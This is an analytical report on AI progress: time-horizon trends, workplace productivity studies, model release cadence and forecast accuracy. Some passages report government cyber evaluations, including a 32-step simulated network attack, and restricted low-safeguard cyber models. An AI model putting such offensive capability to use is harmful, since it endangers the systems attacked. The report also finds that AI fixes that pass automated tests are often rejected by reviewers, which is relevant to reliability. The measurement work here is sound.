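A field that is 50 times behind needs between five and six doublings to catch up. At one doubling every four months, that takes almost two years, which is also METR's estimate of the lag in computer use. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so one narrow weakness can keep a horizon very short. Physical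 work can be harder still. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

In some fields a time horizon makes little sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But video length is a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer, because people can skip to the relevant part. METR had no measured human times for these questions and thinks such times might predict success better than video length does.

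METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it could only include fields with public scores for many models, and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect quick progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost entirely missing from the data.

### Cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has the best separate evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates their 80% horizons. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both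 trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI couldn't tell whether those two models were the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low to make models comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

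Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019. These figures are close to METR's for software, but hacking is also similar to software work. It draws on many of the same skills as programming, and a computer can check whether an attack succeeded.

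AISI also has models attack small simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on an undefended network in 6 of 10 attempts. In biology, which is further from programming, AISI reports that frontier models far surpass experts with PhDs, who score 38% on its questions. It adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

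### Ordinary workplace tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered much more of the economy. From the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks, they kept those that had a written component and for which GPT-4 judged that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They turned more than 6,000 of these tasks into about 12,000 concrete assignments. Each assignment went to five of 41 models, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

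On assignments that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Longer assignments were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same formula to METR's original data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%.

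Mertens and colleagues call METR's pattern a crashing wave, because models go from almost always failing at tasks of a given length to almost always succeeding within a short time. They describe their own pattern as a rising tide, in which models improve at short and long tasks together. They tested whether METR's shortest tasks explained the difference by removing them, but the drop was still 0.99. Errors in their own task lengths could make the curve look flatter than it is, but a typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

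The flat curve also makes the doubling time misleading. The estimated time horizon, meaning the length of assignment that models could complete at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on most of METR's software measures. But doubling an assignment's length lowered success by only about two percentage points, so a gain of about that size was enough to double the horizon. With a curve as steep as METR's, the same rate of improvement would double the horizon about every 11 months.

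Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. On that measure, the share of failures halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. This is still fast, but it sounds much slower than a doubling every 2.7 months, though both figures come from the same ratings. If the pace continued, models would succeed on 88–97% of these assignments by 2030, which the researchers consider a fast scenario. In half of the 22 occupational groups, including legal work, they found no statistically clear link between an assignment's length and success, so a time horizon would mean little there.

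The assignments were also tidier than most work. Each came with all the information the model needed and required no more than 700 words. The model never had to open files, use other software or deal with people.

### Trials with experienced developers

All of these are still tests. To find out whether AI speeds up real work, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

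METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They did more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

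Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the table shows, because the developers and tasks that benefited most were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

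Better models should produce this kind of change, from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. But two trials, one of them missing this much data, aren't enough to measure how fast the benefit is growing.

### Code that passes tests but not review

The early slowdown was surprising because the best models at the time could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark takes real problems reported in open-source projects and checks each fix with automated tests. In practice, a developer submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before merging it.

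For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Reviewers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Across all the problems, the models' approval rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

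Some fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and some worked but were badly written. METR doesn't regard these failures as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, couldn't respond to comments. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

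Whether this gap is widening matters more for the growth trend. Approval rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap is well established, but the evidence that it is widening is weak.

### A company that tried to double its output

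In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and the company's records of who used AI and how much.

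| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, but AI may not be the only reason. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, less than the raw figure of 2.09. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these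 methods understate an effect that grows with use.

They found little sign that developers were gaming the target. Pull requests got bigger, when they would have shrunk if people were splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The rise in output isn't clear evidence that the capability trend has reached the workplace. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both came out during the study, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of developers using AI more. When they added a fake release dated August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones.

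### From code to finished software

More code doesn't always lead to more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, with records of their AI use. They matched developers who took up a tool with similar developers and compared how their work changed. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The total increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

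The gains were much smaller at later stages of software development. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. In the standard formula, with equal weights for both, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

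output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* and *H* are AI and human effort, each starting at 1. If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI effort becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%. (The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but the elasticity is Demirer and colleagues' estimate.)

AI companies may get more out of the extra code that coding agents produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line of code is as useful as before, Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

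### Why real work lags behind tests

Test tasks are usually well defined and self-contained. Lee points out that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Many tasks also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR's second trial involved developers with a median of ten years' experience, who know things about their projects that a model would have to work out. The software company's results fit this explanation. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

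Checking the AI's work takes time too. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes, and it takes *c* minutes to instruct an AI and check its attempt. If the attempt fails, the person does the task by hand. With a success rate of *p*, the average time is c + (1 − p)T, so AI saves time only when *c* is less than pT. For a one-hour task and a 50% success rate, 20 minutes of instructing and checking brings the average down to 50 minutes, but 40 minutes of it brings the average up to 70. A model that never failed would still need the instructions and, until people trusted it, the check. (The times are invented.)

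At the software company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Much of the extra human reviewing was approval without comment.

According to METR, some tasks, such as those where mistakes are hard to spot, are worth automating only if AI succeeds more than 98% of the time. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, models reached 60% success on assignments of about an hour and a half in 2024, but even in 2025 they reached 80% only on assignments of five minutes or less.

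Adoption takes time even under good conditions. The software company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, yet He and colleagues found that output per developer rose slowly, to 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and 2 times after nine. Other companies may also have to connect AI to their own records, satisfy regulators and decide whether the savings justify the cost.

### A delay or a lasting gap

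Someone who believes in the exponential trend can accept all of this and reply that it only delays the effects. Bad code style, slow reviewers and cautious managers don't stop models from improving. If real tasks are 50 times harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, the practical trend grows at the same rate but runs almost two years behind, as with computer use. The results of the developer trials and the growth in commits are at least in the direction this argument predicts.

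This works only if the gap stays about the same size. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double its horizon, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. In fields like self-driving, a test of programming ability becomes a worse guide to progress every year. METR doesn't know whether real tasks lag behind benchmarks by a constant factor or improve at a different rate, because its comparison used only benchmarks, apart from the self-driving data.

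Human bottlenecks are a separate problem for the reply because they limit output until AI also takes over some of people's work. The software company had begun this shift by giving most of its code review to AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect defects that are still unnoticed or code that will be hard to maintain.

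## How rapid model releases affect people who have to keep up

The software company that tried to double its output was working with AI models that kept changing. A study by He and colleagues followed the company from January 2024 to April 2026, and in those 28 months the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times. People who choose, test or regulate AI tools, or teach others to use them, have the same difficulty, because what they learn about one model may not hold for the next.

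### How often new models come out

*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models that four American companies released in 2026 up to 18 November. OpenAI released 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. Twelve of these came out in the last six weeks of that period, an average of about one every three and a half days, compared with about one every nine days earlier in the year.

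The releases came in bursts. This table has all 14 of OpenAI's models and the ones Anthropic sells under the names Opus and Fable:

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic (Opus and Fable) |
|---|---|---|
| January | – | – |
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6 |
| March | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
| May | – | Opus 4.8 |
| June | – | Fable 5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Opus 5 |
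| August | – | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
| October to 18 November | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Fable 5.2 |

The total depends on what counts as a major model. Xinzhiyuan's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, counts only flagships. It lists six from OpenAI by 22 September, compared with ten on Amar Ujala's list by the same date. Adding Anthropic's eight gives an average of one flagship every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more in the same period, which brings the average to one every six days.

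Xinzhiyuan also describes a widely shared chart, according to which OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The interval halved twice in three years, and at that rate the two companies would reach one release a day in about 2032. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted from the chart that there would be one a day by early 2027, which the chart doesn't support. Including other developers would bring the date forward, but how far depends on which ones are counted.

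More releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, points out that many new releases repackage an earlier flagship, often at a new price. For example, GPT-6 Sol and Luna are faster, cheaper models that bring GPT-6 Astra's advances to everyday use. Anthropic's average gap between flagships fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days from July to late September, while OpenAI's rose slightly, from 46 to 51. But the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company.

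Explanations for the crowded release calendar differ. Xinzhiyuan credits AI that helps to build its successors, and notes that the share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, by the company's own figures. The analysts in Sullivan's article are more sceptical. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner says that AI companies time their releases to protect market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations. IT Home's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that four large American developers released or updated models in the first week of September, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC this was partly because everyone was back from their summer holidays.

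### About seven weeks at the top

Time in the lead is a better measure than a count of releases, because a repackaged model doesn't usually set a record. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Sixteen more models had taken the lead by June 2026. In that period, the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by o1.

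Epoch AI's data includes these leaders since GPT-5:

| Model | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
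| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | still leading in June | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |

Each new leader's interval overlaps with that of the model it replaced, so no single change at the top is certain. But the intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro don't overlap. Someone who compared the best models only once every eight or nine months would still have seen the progress clearly.

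Four of the six changes also replaced one OpenAI model with another. In this period, a customer who always had OpenAI's best model would have been behind only for the 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

The ranking of models can change even without a new release. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. In the data Epoch AI used to calculate the seven-week figure, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points. By September, Epoch AI was again counting Fable 5 as a record. It re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift scores slightly. None of these reversals would be a good reason to switch models.

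### Research results about older models

Rigorous studies can take longer than a model stays in the lead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models improve beginners' performance in a biology laboratory. Benchmarks can't measure this, because they don't test manual skill or whether a beginner knows how to get expert-level help from a model. The trial had 153 participants, and the researchers call it the largest public trial of AI's effect on beginners in dual-use synthetic biology, meaning work that could be used for good or harm. They registered the trial in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before learning who had used AI, and had the results judged independently.

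This care makes the results more trustworthy, but it takes time. The AI models in the trial date from mid-2025, when the best score on Epoch AI's index was about 147. The paper came out in February 2026, when the best score was almost 156. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, horizons more than tripled between those dates. By November the best score was 173.

This doesn't show how a repeat of the trial would turn out. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, and beginners have no more manual skill in 2026 than they had in 2025. Better models might change the result a lot if the main obstacle was poor advice, but little if it was manual skill. Only another trial could settle this, and its models would also be old by the time the results were published.

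Some results stay true longer than others. If a 2025 model could help with a task, later models probably can too, unless their developers have added safeguards that block it. A 2025 model's failure to help is only weak evidence about a model released a year later. For example, METR found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down, but its second trial suggests that this no longer holds. Results about people should last longer. Maintainers of open-source projects, for instance, will probably keep rejecting badly written code whichever model wrote it.

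Articles go out of date even faster. In April 2026 Lee reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, was 44.7%, and thought models might begin to saturate it in a year or two. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic let its model use tools, which can raise a score considerably, so the figures may not be comparable. But a reader who relied on the April figure in November would probably have underestimated how well the best models could do on the test.

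### Evaluators can't test everything

When it chooses which models to test, METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own, though it picks some to answer research questions or simply out of curiosity. Comparing its update log with release dates in Epoch AI's data shows how long readers had to wait for an estimate:

| Model | Released | Added to METR's chart | Delay |
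|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
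| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |

METR's estimate for a model appears a median of 36 days after the model's release, which leaves about two weeks of a typical seven-week lead. GPT-5.2's estimate was published one day before Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. METR later added nothing to the chart between early May and mid-August, while Anthropic alone released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5.

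Kinniment and colleagues published their November update three days after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so METR could not have evaluated that model without early access.

Harder tests lengthen the delay. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to do its tasks, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The task would also take four weeks full-time, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR can reuse the recorded time when it tests later models, but only until the task becomes too easy for them.

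Companies also retire old models, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a trend because they can't run new tests on those models. When METR switched to its newer tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because they were no longer publicly available, and others because they needed a different harness or had been far from the frontier.

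Evaluators revise their measures too. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a combined Intelligence Index, corrected errors in one test's answer keys, changed how it grades answers and reset the scale of two of its ratings. These changes are improvements, but scores from before and after them aren't strictly comparable. People who record only the headline number can mistake a revision like this for progress or decline.

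### Products that depend on a model

Many companies build their products on someone else's model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. If the developer retires that model, the companies have to switch to another. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for October, about six months later. Other models have a longer guarantee. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic won't retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

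Switching to a new model can take more than changing its name in the code. Users can't turn off reasoning in Fable 5.2, and it returns an error if a program forces it to use a particular tool. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature, a common setting for how varied a model's answers are. Software that relies on any of these features needs changes before it will work. Prices also change. Google announced that the price of Gemini 4 Carbon would double on 1 December.

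The company then has to check that the product still works, and a higher average score doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an old model handles 900 of a firm's 1,000 test cases and a new one handles 920. The new model may have fixed 50 cases and broken 30 that used to work. Customers who depend on those 30 are worse off, and the firm can find them only by running its own tests. (The numbers are invented.)

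A simple calculation shows how often this is worth doing. Suppose testing and switching costs *c*, and each month of progress makes the best available model worth *g* more per month to the firm. If the firm switches every *T* months, it spends c/T a month on switching. It also loses gT/2 a month on average, because its model is up to date just after a switch and *T* months old just before the next. The total is lowest when

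T = √(2c/g)

With *c* at $20,000 and *g* at $2,500, the firm should switch every four months. The number of models released in those four months doesn't appear in the formula. If progress doubles in speed, the best interval falls to a little under three months. If switching costs only $1,250, it falls to one month. (All the amounts are invented, and the formula assumes steady progress and no forced retirements.)

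Better models can also make a product unnecessary. Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* quotes a 29-year-old software developer in Bengaluru who used to plan with reasonable confidence for a job that needed five engineers for six months. Two model releases later, he says, one or two people might be able to do it. He describes disbelief and even sadness when something that took years to build becomes much less defensible.

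New model releases also make training materials and workplace rules outdated. Google dropped the names Pro and Flash for its Gemini 4 models, so a course that taught people in September to choose between Pro and Flash needed rewriting by November. A policy that approves GPT-5.5 by name would also need updating, but one that requires any model to pass a fixed set of the organisation's own test cases can stay in force when the model changes.

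### Who needs to follow every release?

Technology reporters call the strain of constant updates "model fatigue". IT Home, citing CNBC, reports that chief executives and IT managers spend considerable time and money comparing rival products' prices and abilities. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI company Runpod, calls the fatigue a real problem and says companies have to keep making noise to be noticed. New features add to the updates people have to follow. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) covers one batch of November announcements that included new models from Meta and Anthropic, an AI agent for smartwatches, a way for OpenAI's assistants to use several computers, and mapping tools from Google.

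These accounts come from interviews, mostly with people in the technology industry. They show that some people have this complaint but not how common it is, and they provide little evidence of how doctors, lawyers or teachers cope.

Data on actual use is available for one group, the customers of Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many different models. Vercel found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). By September, almost 17% of the group were using models less than two weeks old. Vercel's customers can change models very easily (a small *c* in the formula), so they probably switch far more often than most organisations do.

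Even here, some old models stay in use. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, was still one of the most widely used, with 20% of teams using it. If its use had halved every six weeks, less than 1% of it would have remained after a year. A six-week half-life may describe expensive flagship models better than cheap models that do routine work well enough.

Most people could reasonably follow far fewer models than the industry releases. Shagun Ohri, who runs the AI company Thundercat, told Mint that her team asks which capability a release has materially improved and whether that improves their own work. Soha's *AI Trung Quốc rơi vào “Khủng hoảng thừa”* reports that users in China increasingly respond only to large gains or price cuts. Once a business uses a model daily, it cares more about stability, predictable results, data security and technical support. Slow adoption also gives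 people time, because an organisation that will spend a year connecting AI to its records has little use for a weekly ranking.

People who ignore small improvements risk missing one that matters a great deal. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, as incremental improvements, but says they took coding agents from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. Neither model took the lead on Epoch AI's index, and a programmer who had tried an agent that summer and given up could not have told from the size of the gain that agents had become reliable.

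That makes the user's own work a better guide than the rankings. With a short test made from tasks that AI had recently failed, the same programmer would have noticed the change in November 2025 and could have ignored most earlier releases.

### Models the public can't use

Even someone who tried every public model would miss the ones AI companies have not yet released. Epoch AI's data lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. With horizons doubling every four months, that delay is about one doubling.

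Some models are never released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The next public Astra model was GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. For most of that time, OpenAI had a newer model, but no progress was visible from public releases in the Astra line.

Companies also restrict access to some of their strongest models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and that OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations and some business customers can use it. Someone who tests Fable 5.2 on a security problem may be measuring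 its safeguards more than its ability.

Someone choosing a tool for work can ignore unreleased models because they can't use them. Officials and researchers who want to know how fast AI is advancing need to account for these models. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was higher than the company's own because METR counted unreleased models.

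## Forecasts, their record, and how to follow the trend

People who plan around AI rely partly on forecasts, because measurements come late and aren't available for some models. Enough forecasts can now be compared with what happened to judge how accurate they were.

### Forecasts against later models

METR's original paper put the doubling time at about seven months. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied about 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the trend.

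Cotra's January forecast, which allowed for a faster pace, gave a 20% chance that time horizons would be under about 15 hours at the end of 2026 and a 20% chance that they would be over about 40. Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and in March she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. In November, Faisal relayed that the best models had reached about one working week. That figure is third-hand, but if it is right, horizons are at the top of her January range and less than half her March guess.

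Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two surprises. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 both performed well above the author's expectations, which the author attributed largely to ordinary variation between models. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations too. If a forecaster's median estimates are sound, about half of results should land above them. Two high results in a row would happen by luck a quarter of the time, and five in a row about 3% of the time. Models released close together share methods, so such runs are more likely than these figures suggest. Still, a run of misses in the same direction is a reason to change the forecast, even when no single miss is.

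Groups of forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. However, Epoch AI found that forecasters as a whole overestimated benchmark scores for 2025.

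Epoch AI's analysis recommends that forecasters as a group change their views only a little because of this. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had predicted faster gains on FrontierMath than people who expected it later, so the same result should affect each group's views differently. Someone can expect rapid benchmark gains but still think human-level AI is decades away, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. A wrong benchmark forecast gives that person little reason to change their date for human-level AI.

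The boldest public predictions were mostly too early. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several, and rates as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of that year, but it did not. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. None did, but a single failure is weak evidence against a 60% forecast, since four in ten such forecasts should fail.

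### The mixed record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it made many specific predictions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would overtake the best programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028.

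An average like this can hide opposite errors. In the comments at Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders explained that a score of 80% for AI companies' finances combined predictions about revenue and valuations. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, so valuations must have been well behind it. The score for AI's help with research was very low mostly because the graders had changed their minds about how large that help was in absolute terms, not about how fast it was growing.

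By November the same scenario looked too slow on one important measure, how much AI speeds up research. In an update that thezvi quotes, the AI Futures Project calculated that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027* if METR is right about Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had given an acceleration like the recent one about a 4% chance.

On a third measure, the scenario is much too optimistic. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. *AI 2027* implied that AI would succeed on tasks more than 100 times as long. Converting the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours gives estimates 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap was predictable, since an expert may need only a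 tenth of the time that METR's scale assigns to a task.

These results are compatible because they measure different things at different dates. Saying only that *AI 2027* was right or wrong is too vague to check.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Three months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. After METR's November report, Eli Lifland moved his median for a different milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, from about 2030 to 2027.

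Several other forecasters also shortened their timelines that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that they belong to a small circle, most of whom still consider extreme risks a few years away, not a few months. They were largely reacting to one heavily redacted report, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent pieces of evidence. Thezvi argues that many of them were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures forecasters all expect one that year unless companies deliberately slow down.

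### Why people underestimate exponential growth

People who extrapolate exponential growth by intuition usually guess far too low. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each step, so five steps later it reaches about 22,000. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extrapolate series and graphs like this one. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth made the errors worse. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

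*Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans tended to perceive the growth in cases as linear early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Encouragingly, instructions to avoid this mistake raised their estimates and their support for social distancing.

This bias may explain why newcomers are surprised by AI, but it doesn't explain the forecasting errors of METR and Cotra. Both worked from doubling times, so they had the right kind of curve, but they assumed too slow a rate. Forecasters can avoid the bias by calculating growth instead of guessing it, but they need new data to correct the rate.

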